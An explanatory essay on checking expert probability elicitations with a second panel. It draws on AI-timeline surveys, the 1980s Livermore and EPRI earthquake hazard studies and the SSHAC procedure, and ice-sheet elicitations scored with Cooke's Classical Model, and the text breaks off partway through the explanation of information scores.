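# Using a second panel to check expert probability distributions about AI timelines and risks

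## What an elicited distribution is and what a second panel can test

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numbers, usually probabilities, about things that nobody can yet measure. Nuclear engineers use it for rare accidents, and climate scientists use it for the melting of ice sheets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys that had asked when machines would match human abilities, the earliest from 1972. A single date doesn't show how sure the expert is, so careful organisers ask for several dates or several probabilities. The result is an elicited distribution, which gives the chance that the event will have happened by each of many years.

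These answers are hard to check. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day and has a record of hundreds of forecasts within a year, but a researcher who gives machines an even chance of outdoing people at everything by 2047 has no such record. Estimates of harm are also hard to check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that scarce data on realised harm makes models like theirs hard to validate.

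A second panel is any separate group whose work is used to check the first group's answers. Its members may answer the same questions, guess what the first group said, or review the first group's reasons. How much they can find out depends on what the original numbers mean, how the organisers combined them, and how much the two groups have in common.

### From three answers to a curve

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. One milestone they asked about was "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

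Nobody can give a probability for every future year, so each respondent gave three points on the curve. Half of them received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. These answers are quantiles. A person's 10% quantile is the date by which they think HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving, and their 50% quantile is their median. The other half received three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and gave a probability for each.

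The two formats should describe the same distribution, but respondents answer them differently. Adamczewski (2024) reexamined the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The two groups were random halves of one population, so the wording alone produced the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and they gave both equal weight.

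Three points don't determine a full distribution, so the survey team fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's answers. Such a curve can match two of the points exactly but often misses the third. Adamczewski shows a respondent who gave a 90% probability by a date 150 years away, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such misfits barely changed the result across the whole sample. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve must also eventually reach 100%, so it cannot represent somebody who thinks HLMI may never come. The smooth line in a published chart therefore combines three numbers from the expert with a good deal of filling-in by the analyst. Averaged over respondents, the fitted curves give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

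### Calibration, coverage and scores

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, use a jar of 250 marbles to distinguish accuracy from certainty. A guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. A person who says "between 240 and 260, with 90% confidence" is more certain than one who says "between 200 and 300". Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches the results, so claims they give 90% should turn out true about nine times in ten.

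For ranges, this is measured by interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the experts' stated ranges. If somebody gives ten 90% ranges and eight contain the truth, coverage is 80%. That is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated person would capture eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. Coverage is much more informative with many questions, and where organisers have had many, the results have mostly been poor. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which 530 experts answered seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers knew. A conventional statistical test rejected the stated probabilities of all but 140 of the experts.

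Coverage alone is also easy to game, because a range from tomorrow to the year 3000 will contain nearly any outcome. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into one number. They want the rule to be proper, meaning that people get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

The Brier score is the usual example. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so low is good. Suppose an expert gives 70% to the claim that an AI system will pass some test by the end of next year. If it passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. An expert who sincerely believes 70% expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% changes the possible scores to 0.01 and 0.81 and worsens the expected score to 0.25.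 In general a person who believes *p* and reports *q* expects

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

and the second term vanishes only when the report is honest. With plain distance in place of the square, this protection disappears: the honest 70% then carries an expected penalty of 0.42 and a false 100% only 0.30, so the rule would reward bluster.

Unlike all of these measures, disagreement coverage does not require outcomes. It is the extent to which a panel's pooled distribution spans the views of informed people outside the panel. Ten engineers from one laboratory may produce a narrow, confident distribution that leaves out what half the field thinks, and they may still be right. Disagreement coverage describes opinion, so a panel can have it without being calibrated, and vice versa.

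### Pooling, and what it can erase

To pool is to combine several experts' distributions into one, and the choice of method can decide whether a dissenting view survives.

Suppose one expert gives an 80% range of 2028 to 2034 for some milestone, meaning a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2034, and another gives a range of 2060 to 2100. An organiser who averages quantiles takes the midpoint of the two early dates, 2044, and of the two late ones, 2067. The pooled 80% range is then 2044 to 2067, which excludes the first expert's entire range. An organiser who averages probabilities instead takes the mean of the experts' probabilities that the milestone will happen by each year. For 2034, the first expert gives 90% and the second practically nothing, so the pooled probability is 45%. For 2060, the first gives practically 100% and the second 10%, so it is 55%. This pooled distribution preserves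 both views, with only about 10% of the probability falling between 2034 and 2060.

If both experts hold symmetrical, bell-shaped distributions, the two pools compare as follows.

| | Averaging quantiles | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 2044 to 2067 | 2029 to 2093 |
| Chance by 2034 | under 1% | 45% |
| Chance between 2044 and 2067 | 80% | about 10% |

So the first method puts four fifths of its probability on a period that the first expert rules out and the second thinks unlikely. Cooke gives the general reason, which is that the spread of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts are. If the second expert's range were a century later, at 2160–2200, the pooled range would be 2094–2117, which is still 23 years wide.

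*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that both methods give the same mean and that the quantile average is always sharper. The probability average's extra width helps when experts are overconfident, as those in the 49 studies usually are. Cooke tested both methods on the seed questions from those studies and rejected the quantile average as statistically inaccurate in 28 of them and the probability average in 2. But if each expert is already well calibrated, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that averaging their probabilities gives a range that is too wide.

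Neither method shows disagreement directly. A pooled 35% can come from a group where everyone says 35%, or from one where half say 5% and half say 65%. The HLMI answers look more like the second case. When asked about a date 20 years off, the middle 70% of respondents gave probabilities from 4% to 75%. For this reason, Adamczewski recommends printing the spread of individual answers around any pooled curve.

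Pooling also complicates comparisons between panels. Zhang and colleagues took the median of their respondents' fitted gamma parameters where the earlier survey in the series had averaged probabilities. On their own data the median method gave a steeper, more confident-looking curve, with nearly the same 50% year. A reader who set that curve beside an older one without correcting for the method could conclude that researchers had grown surer, when only the arithmetic had changed. (The team re-analysed the older data to avoid this.)

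A second panel can test disagreement coverage before the outcome is known. Suppose five informed outsiders give medians of 2030, 2033, 2045, 2070 and 2085 for the milestone above. The quantile-averaged range contains one of these medians and the probability-averaged range contains all five, so the quantile average has failed as a summary of informed opinion.

Recruiting the outsiders from the same conferences as the first panel can spoil the test, because the organisers will tend to hear the same views again. Asking the two panels differently worded questions can also spoil it, because part of the apparent spread in these surveys comes from the questions. Adamczewski allows that a purist might call expert opinion on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) unstable rather than divided.

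### Panels whose members see one another's answers

So far we have assumed that each expert answers alone. In many panels the experts interact, and how they do so affects how much independent evidence the panel provides.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, describes how experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, usually statistical, and answer again in further rounds. At the end, the organisers express the group's opinion as a statistic. Dalkey reports pronounced convergence, with a wide spread of answers in the first round that narrows in each later round.

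Experts' estimates may converge because a colleague had better evidence, or because experts are uncomfortable standing apart from the median. Readers can't tell which from the narrower spread alone.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. A varied group of experts looks into the questions, and each expert gives a private estimate. The experts then see how their estimates compare and discuss them with a facilitator, to share evidence and clarify what the questions mean rather than to reach consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

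For a quantity, an expert answering in the IDEA format states

1. the lowest plausible value,
2. the highest plausible value,
3. a best guess,
4. how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the truth.

For the probability of a single event, the protocol omits the fourth step, which would ask experts how confident they are in their own confidence. Experts give the extremes before their best guess so that they consider the extremes properly instead of adjusting outwards from a number they have already written down. The result is a best guess with bounds. Hemming and colleagues say that the basic protocol does not yield a full probability distribution, and that turning its answers into one requires further assumptions.

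Experts who discuss a question share their errors as well as their knowledge, so twenty people who have debated it for two weeks provide fewer than twenty independent opinions. A second panel has the same problem if it sees the first panel's answers before forming its own.

### Four uses of a second panel

The simplest way to use a second panel is to ask it the same questions. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 with a fresh sample of machine-learning researchers, whose forecasts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The 2016 survey, analysed in the same way, had given 2058. This comparison tests repeatability, and the close match indicates that the answer did not depend on which researchers happened to reply. If the new panel comes from a different population, repeating the questions also tests disagreement coverage. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute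 put the same question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) to AI experts and to superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming that most of the institute's panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

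Organisers can also ask a second panel to predict the first panel's answers and score it on how close it gets, which is called reciprocal scoring. Its great practical advantage is that the results are available within weeks. The score measures how well outsiders understand what the first panel thinks. People may be worse at this than they suppose. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much", although the survey's answers on that timing were scattered across almost the whole scale. Reciprocal scoring doesn't test whether the first panel is right, so the second panel can score perfectly even if the first panel's forecast is twenty years out.

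Reviewers who read the first panel's reasons can find a misread question, a step that doesn't follow, evidence nobody considered, or two experts who reached the same number from contradictory premises. None of these problems is visible from the numbers alone. But reviewers can miss faults, and a good argument can still end in a bad probability.

Finally, the two panels can compete on questions that resolve, meaning that they receive an answer under criteria fixed in advance. Of the four uses, only this one measures calibration. It works on questions with short deadlines, so we can learn about AGI from it only by assuming that skill over one year carries over to twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours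 and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The panels' medians were within six minutes of each other, and the measured length had already risen most of the way to both with more than seven months left in the year.

### Why agreement shows so little

When two panels agree, it is natural to feel reassured. A little algebra shows how far the feeling is justified.

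Write each panel's median as the true date plus an error, and split the error into a part *S* that both panels share and a part *E* that belongs to one panel alone:

first median = true date + *S* + *E*₁

second median = true date + *S* + *E*₂

Subtracting the second panel's estimate from the first's leaves *E*₁ − *E*₂, because the true date and the shared error *S* cancel. Comparing the panels therefore cannot reveal the shared error, however large it is.

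Suppose one panel's median is 2048, the other's is 2050, and the event happens in 2030. The medians are too late by 18 and 20 years, and they are 2 years apart. If the event happened in 2049 instead, they would still be 2 years apart, but each would be off by only 1 year.

Disagreement between panels is more informative than agreement. If two medians are 2030 and 2060, at least one panel is wrong by 15 years or more, whatever the true date. The larger of the two errors is always at least half the gap. Rae and Alexander make a similar point about individual experts when they call reliability, by which they mean agreement, a prerequisite for accuracy. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two panels with the same median could both be wrong by any amount. The 2026 panels' medians for AGI are three years apart, so at least one is wrong by eighteen months or more. That is small compared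 with the experts' own uncertainty, since they put half their probability outside the years 2039 to 2065. The superforecasters' agreement is no reason to narrow that range.

We should expect the panels to share some error, because they read the same papers, watch the same product launches and answer the same wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a historical tendency, which Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh described in 2014, to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead whatever the current year. The review leaves open whether this tendency persists in recent surveys. 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compared five kinds of forecaster and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. If their errors had been independent, some groups' estimates should have proved too early and moved later. The groups may all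 have responded sensibly to the same news, but that would mean they had all been missing the same thing before it came, and comparing them then would not have exposed it.

Shared error also limits what averaging can do. The variance of an average of several quantities is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by the square of their number; Cooke uses this formula in the analysis of quantile averaging. For two panels whose errors have the same variance *σ*² and a correlation *ρ*, it reduces to

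*σ*² (1 + *ρ*) / 2.

If the two panels' errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and averaging the panels halves the error variance. If *ρ* is 0.8, the average keeps 90% of the variance, so if each panel's typical error is 15 years, the average's is about 14.2 years. More panels hardly help at that correlation, since ten leave 82% of the variance and no number brings it below 80%. The two panels will still look reassuringly close to each other, with a typical gap of about 9 years, compared with 21 for independent panels.

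The 0.8 correlation is an assumption. Measuring the real correlation takes many resolved questions, and no questions about AGI dates have resolved yet. Recruiting people who think differently may lower the correlation, and is probably a better use of money than recruiting more people who think like the current panel. Reviewers who examine the first panel's reasons can sometimes catch a shared error early if they know something that panel did not. Otherwise, the error can be found only once the outcome is known.

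### Why one outcome does not settle it either

If a panel gives an event a 20% chance and the event happens, the panel's Brier score is 0.64, which is poor. But events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the forecast may still have been right. A single event can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. Over a hundred independent questions at 20%, a calibrated panel should see about 20 events, give or take about 4. If 60 happened, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

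A single event can still favour one panel over another. If one panel gave the event a 20% chance and another gave it 80%, its occurrence shifts the odds four to one towards the second panel. The shift is smaller when the forecasts are closer, and there is none when they are equal. It is also small when a catastrophe that both panels thought unlikely doesn't occur. Suppose one panel gives a 5% chance of an AI disaster by 2035 and another gives 1%. If no disaster occurs by then, the evidence favours the second panel by only 99 to 95, even though the first panel's probability was five times higher.

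Forecasts of dates are also difficult to score. Zhang and colleagues imagine a forecast that an event will happen by 7 July, when it happens on the 14th. A score tied to the deadline counts this as a miss. An elicited distribution gives a probability for every date, so an organiser can score the whole curve and give credit for coming close. But the event has only one arrival date, so if the organiser scores forty yearly probabilities from the curve, the forty scores are correlated. Asking about many milestones is better. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks besides HLMI, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, although these outcomes are not independent tests either where one advance in AI brings several tasks within reach.

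## Two expert studies of earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants

In the 1980s two American organisations separately asked earth scientists how often earthquakes would shake the nuclear power plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Large earthquakes are rare there, but one struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, to assess the chance of others along the eastern seaboard. The Commission funded a study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre, and recommended that the industry carry out its own, partly for comparison. A consortium of utilities hired the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, to do the second study.

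Both studies were probabilistic seismic hazard analyses (PSHAs), whose main product is a hazard curve. For each strength of shaking, the curve gives the probability that a site will experience stronger shaking in any one year. Engineers often express strength as a fraction of gravity, *g*, and shaking above about 0.2*g* is potentially damaging. To draw a curve, analysts need to know how often earthquakes of each size occur in each area, and how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from them. Eastern earthquake records are too sparse to answer either question, so both organisations relied on expert judgment.

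### The two panels and the gap between them

Livermore questioned its experts individually. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes two groups. Eleven seismicity experts each drew a map of earthquake zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occurred in each zone. Five ground-motion experts each supplied several models of how shaking fades with distance. A computer paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert, making 55 pairs, and sampled at random from the uncertainties the experts had stated.

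EPRI put its earth scientists into six teams and questioned each team as a unit. Its own analysts, rather than an expert panel, developed and weighted the ground-motion models, as Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues recount in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997). EPRI's results covered 56 of Livermore's 69 sites. Some experts served on both EPRI's and Livermore's panels.

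The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order. Cornell (1991), in *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard Curves*, compared some 70 sites and found that the medians were quite similar, generally within a factor of two of each other at 0.2*g*. But Livermore's means were consistently higher, and the National Research Council, in a later review of the reforms that followed, said the mean curves differed by orders of magnitude.

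Regulators could not simply ignore the means, because under decision theory the mean is the figure to act on. Someone who thinks an annual probability is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 should act on the average, about one in 2,000.

### Why the means differed more

Suppose five experts estimate the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed some level. Four say one in 100,000 and the fifth says one in 1,000. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is about one in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of it. A low outlier has little effect. If the fifth expert says one in 10 million instead, the mean is about one in 125,000, close to the other four experts' estimate of one in 100,000.

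The model from Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert could dominate the upper end of the results, especially at sites on rock, and other specialists questioned its assumptions. In its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), the Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites, recommended using the median curves from both studies and leaving the fifth expert's model out of Livermore's. This gave stable numbers, but a median stays the same however high the upper estimates go, which is a drawback when those estimates concern damage to a reactor.

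Even without an outlier, a less certain panel will tend to have a higher mean. Livermore found that its uncertainty about the annual probability was roughly lognormal, as the Department of Energy notes, meaning that it looks bell-shaped on a scale where equal steps multiply the probability by equal amounts. For such a distribution

mean = median × exp(*σ*² / 2),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the probability's natural logarithm. If the 85th percentile is 5 times the median, the mean is 3.3 times the median. If the 85th percentile is 20 times the median, the mean is 65 times the median. Two panels could therefore agree exactly on the median and differ twentyfold on the mean, just because one of them was less sure or took in a wider range of opinion. Livermore did take in a wider range, with more ground-motion models than EPRI.

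Sobel's revised tables still show the effect. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, the median annual probability of shaking above 1,000 cm/s² (about 1*g*) is 0.33 in a million. The mean is 7 in a million, which is higher than the 85th percentile of 5.3 in a million.

### What Livermore changed

In 1987, Livermore initially said the results differed because the studies had counted earthquakes above different minimum sizes and used different ground-motion models, and because only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. The Research Council points out that this explained the different results but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the problem to how the organisers had questioned the experts.

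The number of earthquakes *N* that a zone produces usually falls with magnitude *m* according to the Gutenberg–Richter relationship,

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*.

Livermore's questionnaire had asked for *a* and *b*, and then for the uncertainty in each. Separate ranges can produce combinations that no expert believes. Suppose the records for some zone show about one magnitude 4 earthquake a year, and an expert thinks *b* lies between 0.8 and 1.0. A *b* of 0.8 then requires an *a* of 3.2, which gives a magnitude 7 earthquake every 250 years. A *b* of 1.0 requires an *a* of 4.0, which gives one every 1,000 years. A computer that draws the two numbers independently will sometimes combine an *a* of 4.0 with a *b* of 0.8. That gives a magnitude 7 earthquake every 40 years, but also six magnitude 4 earthquakes a year, which contradicts the records.

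In 1992 Livermore went back to its experts and interviewed them. It showed the seismicity experts the curves their old answers implied, alongside curves from the historical record, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. It also gathered the ground-motion experts for a workshop on recent research and then asked them about shaking at specific magnitudes and distances. The seismicity experts' preferred rates hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank considerably. Mean hazard at 0.2*g* fell by a factor of 5 to 30, and the new earthquake rates alone reduced it about fivefold.

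Accounts differ on how far this closed the gap with EPRI. The Research Council says the means still differed by small factors, which it considers satisfactory agreement given the uncertainties. A later Livermore report, *Comparison of the PSHA results*, calls the differences after the update substantial. Sobel found the largest differences at sites on soil and at sites with few earthquakes. The convergence is not independent confirmation, because the same experts revised their answers after EPRI had published its lower ones.

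Comparing the panels had shown that something was wrong but not what it was, so Livermore had to examine its own questions to find the fault.

### Representing the whole field

In early 1993 the Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, a group of seven specialists led by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to reconcile the two studies. The committee concluded that the differences came mostly from how organisers handled their experts, so it decided to write a procedure for future studies instead.

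Budnitz and colleagues say that a study should represent "the center, the body, and the range of technical interpretations" in the informed technical community. They mean the views that specialists in general would hold if they had seen the same data and joined the same discussions as the panel. In the previous section's terms, this aim is disagreement coverage.

The procedure gives experts distinct jobs. A proponent defends a particular hypothesis. An evaluator listens to the proponents, challenges their evidence and weighs all the credible hypotheses, including ones they dislike. An integrator combines the evaluations into a single distribution for the whole community and takes responsibility for it. The same person can do different jobs at different stages, as long as everyone keeps the jobs separate.

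The committee set out four levels of study, and lets organisers choose a different level for each question within a study.

| Level | How the organisers gather judgments |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the literature and weighs the models |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and specialists with local knowledge |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators gives formal judgments, which a facilitator helps to develop and combines |

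At Level 4, the evaluators give their own distribution and then estimate the distribution of views in the whole field. People may find it easier to agree on the field's distribution. In the committee's workshops, ground-motion experts disagreed about which single model they would use, but gave very similar weights when they could divide the weight among all the models.

The integrator can also handle outliers by considering the views of the whole field. In one earlier study, an expert was certain of earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives such an opinion a weight of 20%. If only one specialist in a hundred holds it, the committee would give it 1%. In the five-expert example above, cutting the high estimate's weight from 20% to 1% lowers the mean from about one in 4,800 to about one in 50,000.

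The lone expert might be right. The committee reserves down-weighting for experts who are far from the rest of the panel and cannot support their view with solid data or reasoning. But the integrator and the other panellists judge whether the support is solid, so if they share a mistake, they could down-weight the one member who has avoided it.

### Reviewers who watch the study as it runs

The second panel in this procedure is a peer review panel. The reviewers check that the study has covered the range of views in the field, treated uncertainty properly and documented its work, but they don't produce a hazard curve of their own.

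In a late-stage review, reviewers read a nearly finished report, while in a participatory review they have access throughout and comment at several points. Participatory review can catch problems while they are still easy to fix. If reviewers notice before the first workshop that nobody has invited the proponents of a major hypothesis, the organisers can still invite them, but if the omission is noticed only in the final draft, much of the work may need repeating. Budnitz and colleagues call late-stage review a gamble, though often an informed one.

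At Levels 1 to 3, where a single integrator does the whole analysis, they consider participatory review strongly advisable, if not essential. At Level 4, they think a late review of the earth science can be good enough, since the panellists have already challenged one another, but they warn against leaving the review of the procedure until the end.

Reviewers who spend years with a project may lose their objectivity. The Research Council's panel faced this risk because the Commission had asked it to comment on the committee's work in progress. It chose what it called "arms-length" interaction, with three joint meetings and a formal letter on the draft. One panel member also attended some of the committee's own meetings.

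The committee's method has remained in use. Federal rules require applicants to address the uncertainty in their earthquake estimates, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued practical guidelines for the method 15 years after the original report. Ake, Munson and colleagues (2018) revised the advice again in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. In its work on a new earthquake model for the central and eastern states, EPRI describes participatory review as fundamental to quality and continues it throughout a project.

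### What the reviewers can and cannot test

Reviewers who attend the workshops can notice a missing hypothesis, or an evaluator who is acting as a proponent. They can ask for the earthquake rates that an expert's answers imply and compare them with the historical record. This comparison would have exposed the problem with *a* and *b*. They can also ask how much the result changes when one expert's model is left out.

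Nobody can check the hazard curve directly, because strong shaking occurs too rarely to measure how often it happens. Suppose the annual probability of exceeding some level is one in 10,000 at each of 69 sites. Over 30 years, the expected number of exceedances across all the sites is about 0.2, and if the sites are independent there is an 81% chance of seeing none. If the real probability is three times higher, the chance of seeing none is still 54%. Thirty years without an exceedance would therefore favour the lower probability by only about three to two. The region also has almost no instrumental records of shaking.

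The estimates have since changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had used one in 100,000 as its reference value for the annual probability that shaking would exceed a plant's design level, based on median hazard at 29 sites. The Commission's *Issue 199* reports that preliminary work by the Geological Survey in 2004 suggested the value had risen to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models. The newer figure could also be wrong. But the medians were the part of the 1980s results on which Livermore and EPRI agreed, and their agreement did not indicate that research would move the median so far.

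### Cost and the supply of reviewers

An obvious objection is that such studies take a lot of time and effort. The Level 3 study that produced the new earthquake model for the central and eastern states ran from April 2008 to December 2011, according to PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*. Even for a Level 1 study, Budnitz and colleagues expect peer review to take 10% to 20% of the total effort.

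The committee's main reply is that organisers should spend the money where experts disagree. It gives the example of a large suspension bridge in Illinois, where specialists dispute the evidence for big prehistoric earthquakes. The organisers could bring the specialists together to debate that one issue, and use the literature to settle everything else. Plant owners can also share the cost, because a site study can start from an existing regional model. These replies seem adequate for nuclear plants, where mistakes are very expensive. For smaller projects, the committee accepts that a fuller study often isn't worth the money.

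The other objection is that the reviewers come from the same small field as the people they review. The committee requires this because it wants reviewers to be recognised experts in the subject. The same people therefore keep appearing in different roles. Cornell introduced the modern form of the analysis in 1968, advised the Department of Energy on the two studies in 1991 and then sat on the committee. Kevin Coppersmith, another member, co-wrote the 2018 guidance.

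The case for insiders is that outsiders would struggle to notice a missing hypothesis. The committee also wants the procedure's reviewers to know about statistics and expert elicitation, which brings in some people who are not earth scientists. Organisers can add a late review by people who have had no contact with the project. Outside reviewers help with some errors more than others. A statistician from outside the field could have spotted the problem with Livermore's *a* and *b*, but could not have known that both studies' ground-motion models would look out of date fifteen years later. Seismologists in the 1980s couldn't have known that either.

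## Ice-sheet experts tested on questions with known answers

The Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets hold enough water to raise the sea by about 65 metres. Only a small part of that could arrive this century, but people who build sea walls need to know how much to allow for, and computer models of the ice don't yet give reliable forecasts. Climate scientists have therefore turned to expert elicitation but, like the earthquake specialists, they won't know for decades whether the experts were right. So in two ice-sheet studies, the organisers tested their experts on seed questions and gave those who scored better more influence over the forecast.

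*An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) used a questionnaire. Of the 26 leading scientists invited in 2010, 14 answered, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) gathered judgments from 22 experts at two workshops in early 2018, one in Washington and one near London. Both studies used the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. The method is named after classical statistics because it treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the data support that hypothesis.

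### Targets and seeds

The ice sheets' effect on sea level depends on how much snow they gain, how much meltwater runs off them and how much ice they discharge into the sea. The 2018 experts estimated each of these processes for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, under warming of 2 °C and of 5 °C, at four dates from 2050 to 2300. For each of the resulting 72 target questions, an expert gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A computer then combined the estimates for the processes into a total, using the experts' views on which extremes would tend to occur together.

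The same experts answered 16 seed questions in the same format. A seed from the earlier study asked for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/10, in kilograms per square metre. A glaciologist would know roughly what to expect but probably not the exact figure, so the answer shows how well the expert judges the limits of their own knowledge. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues say in the supplement to the 2019 paper that they prefer seeds about measurements due in the near future but also accept unfamiliar combinations of past data.

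The 2013 questionnaire asked experts to rate their own expertise, and two critics assumed that these ratings had affected the weights. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, replied that they had left the self-ratings out and relied on the seed questions.

### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above the range. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the formula for comparing this pattern with the results. For *N* seeds, let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares that landed in each bin and *p*₁ to *p*₄ the expected shares. The test statistic is

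2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

The measure is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, according to the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores closer to 1 are better.

Take an expert who answers ten seeds. Two true answers fall below the expert's range, three in each middle bin, and two above the range. Each outer bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277 and each middle bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The four add up to 0.311, and multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of about 6.2. The calibration score is then about 0.10. (The chi-square distribution is only an approximation for so few questions. Adding up the exact probabilities of all the outcomes at least this bad gives 0.06.)

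Other results on ten seeds would score as follows.

| Below, lower middle, upper middle, above | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 3, 3, 4 | 11.8 | 0.008 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The second and third experts both captured six answers out of ten, but the third scores much worse because all of the third's misses were in the same direction. Scores also fall very quickly as the number of misses increases, which matters a good deal when the scores are used as weights.

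Ten questions are too few to reliably identify even a badly overconfident expert. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. That expert will still capture eight or more answers out of ten about one time in six, and could match the pattern in the top row, which earns the highest score possible with ten seeds. With the 16 seeds of the 2018 study, the chance of doing about as well (13 or more) is one in 15. With four seeds, the expert would capture all four about one time in eight. Bamber and Aspinall report using four seeds and say that more would have been desirable, but later tables in the same study list 11 seeds and 10 experts.

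### From scores to weights

Calibration alone would let an expert score well with uselessly wide ranges, so the Classical Model also scores information, meaning how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question, the organisers find the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and, for a seed, the true answer, and extend it by 10% at both ends. They then compare the expert's distribution *f*, with the probability spread evenly between quantiles, to a flat distribution *g* over the whole interval. The information score is the average over the questions:

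Inf = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*f*ᵢ | *g*ᵢ),

where *I* is the same kind of sum as in the calibration score. Suppose the interval for some question runs from 0 to 100 cm. Expert A answers 20, 30 and 40 cm, and Expert B answers 10, 30 and 60 cm. A's information is

0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.6) = 1.16,

and B's comes to 0.41 by the same method. The true answer plays almost no part in this score, so A could raise it further just by narrowing the range.

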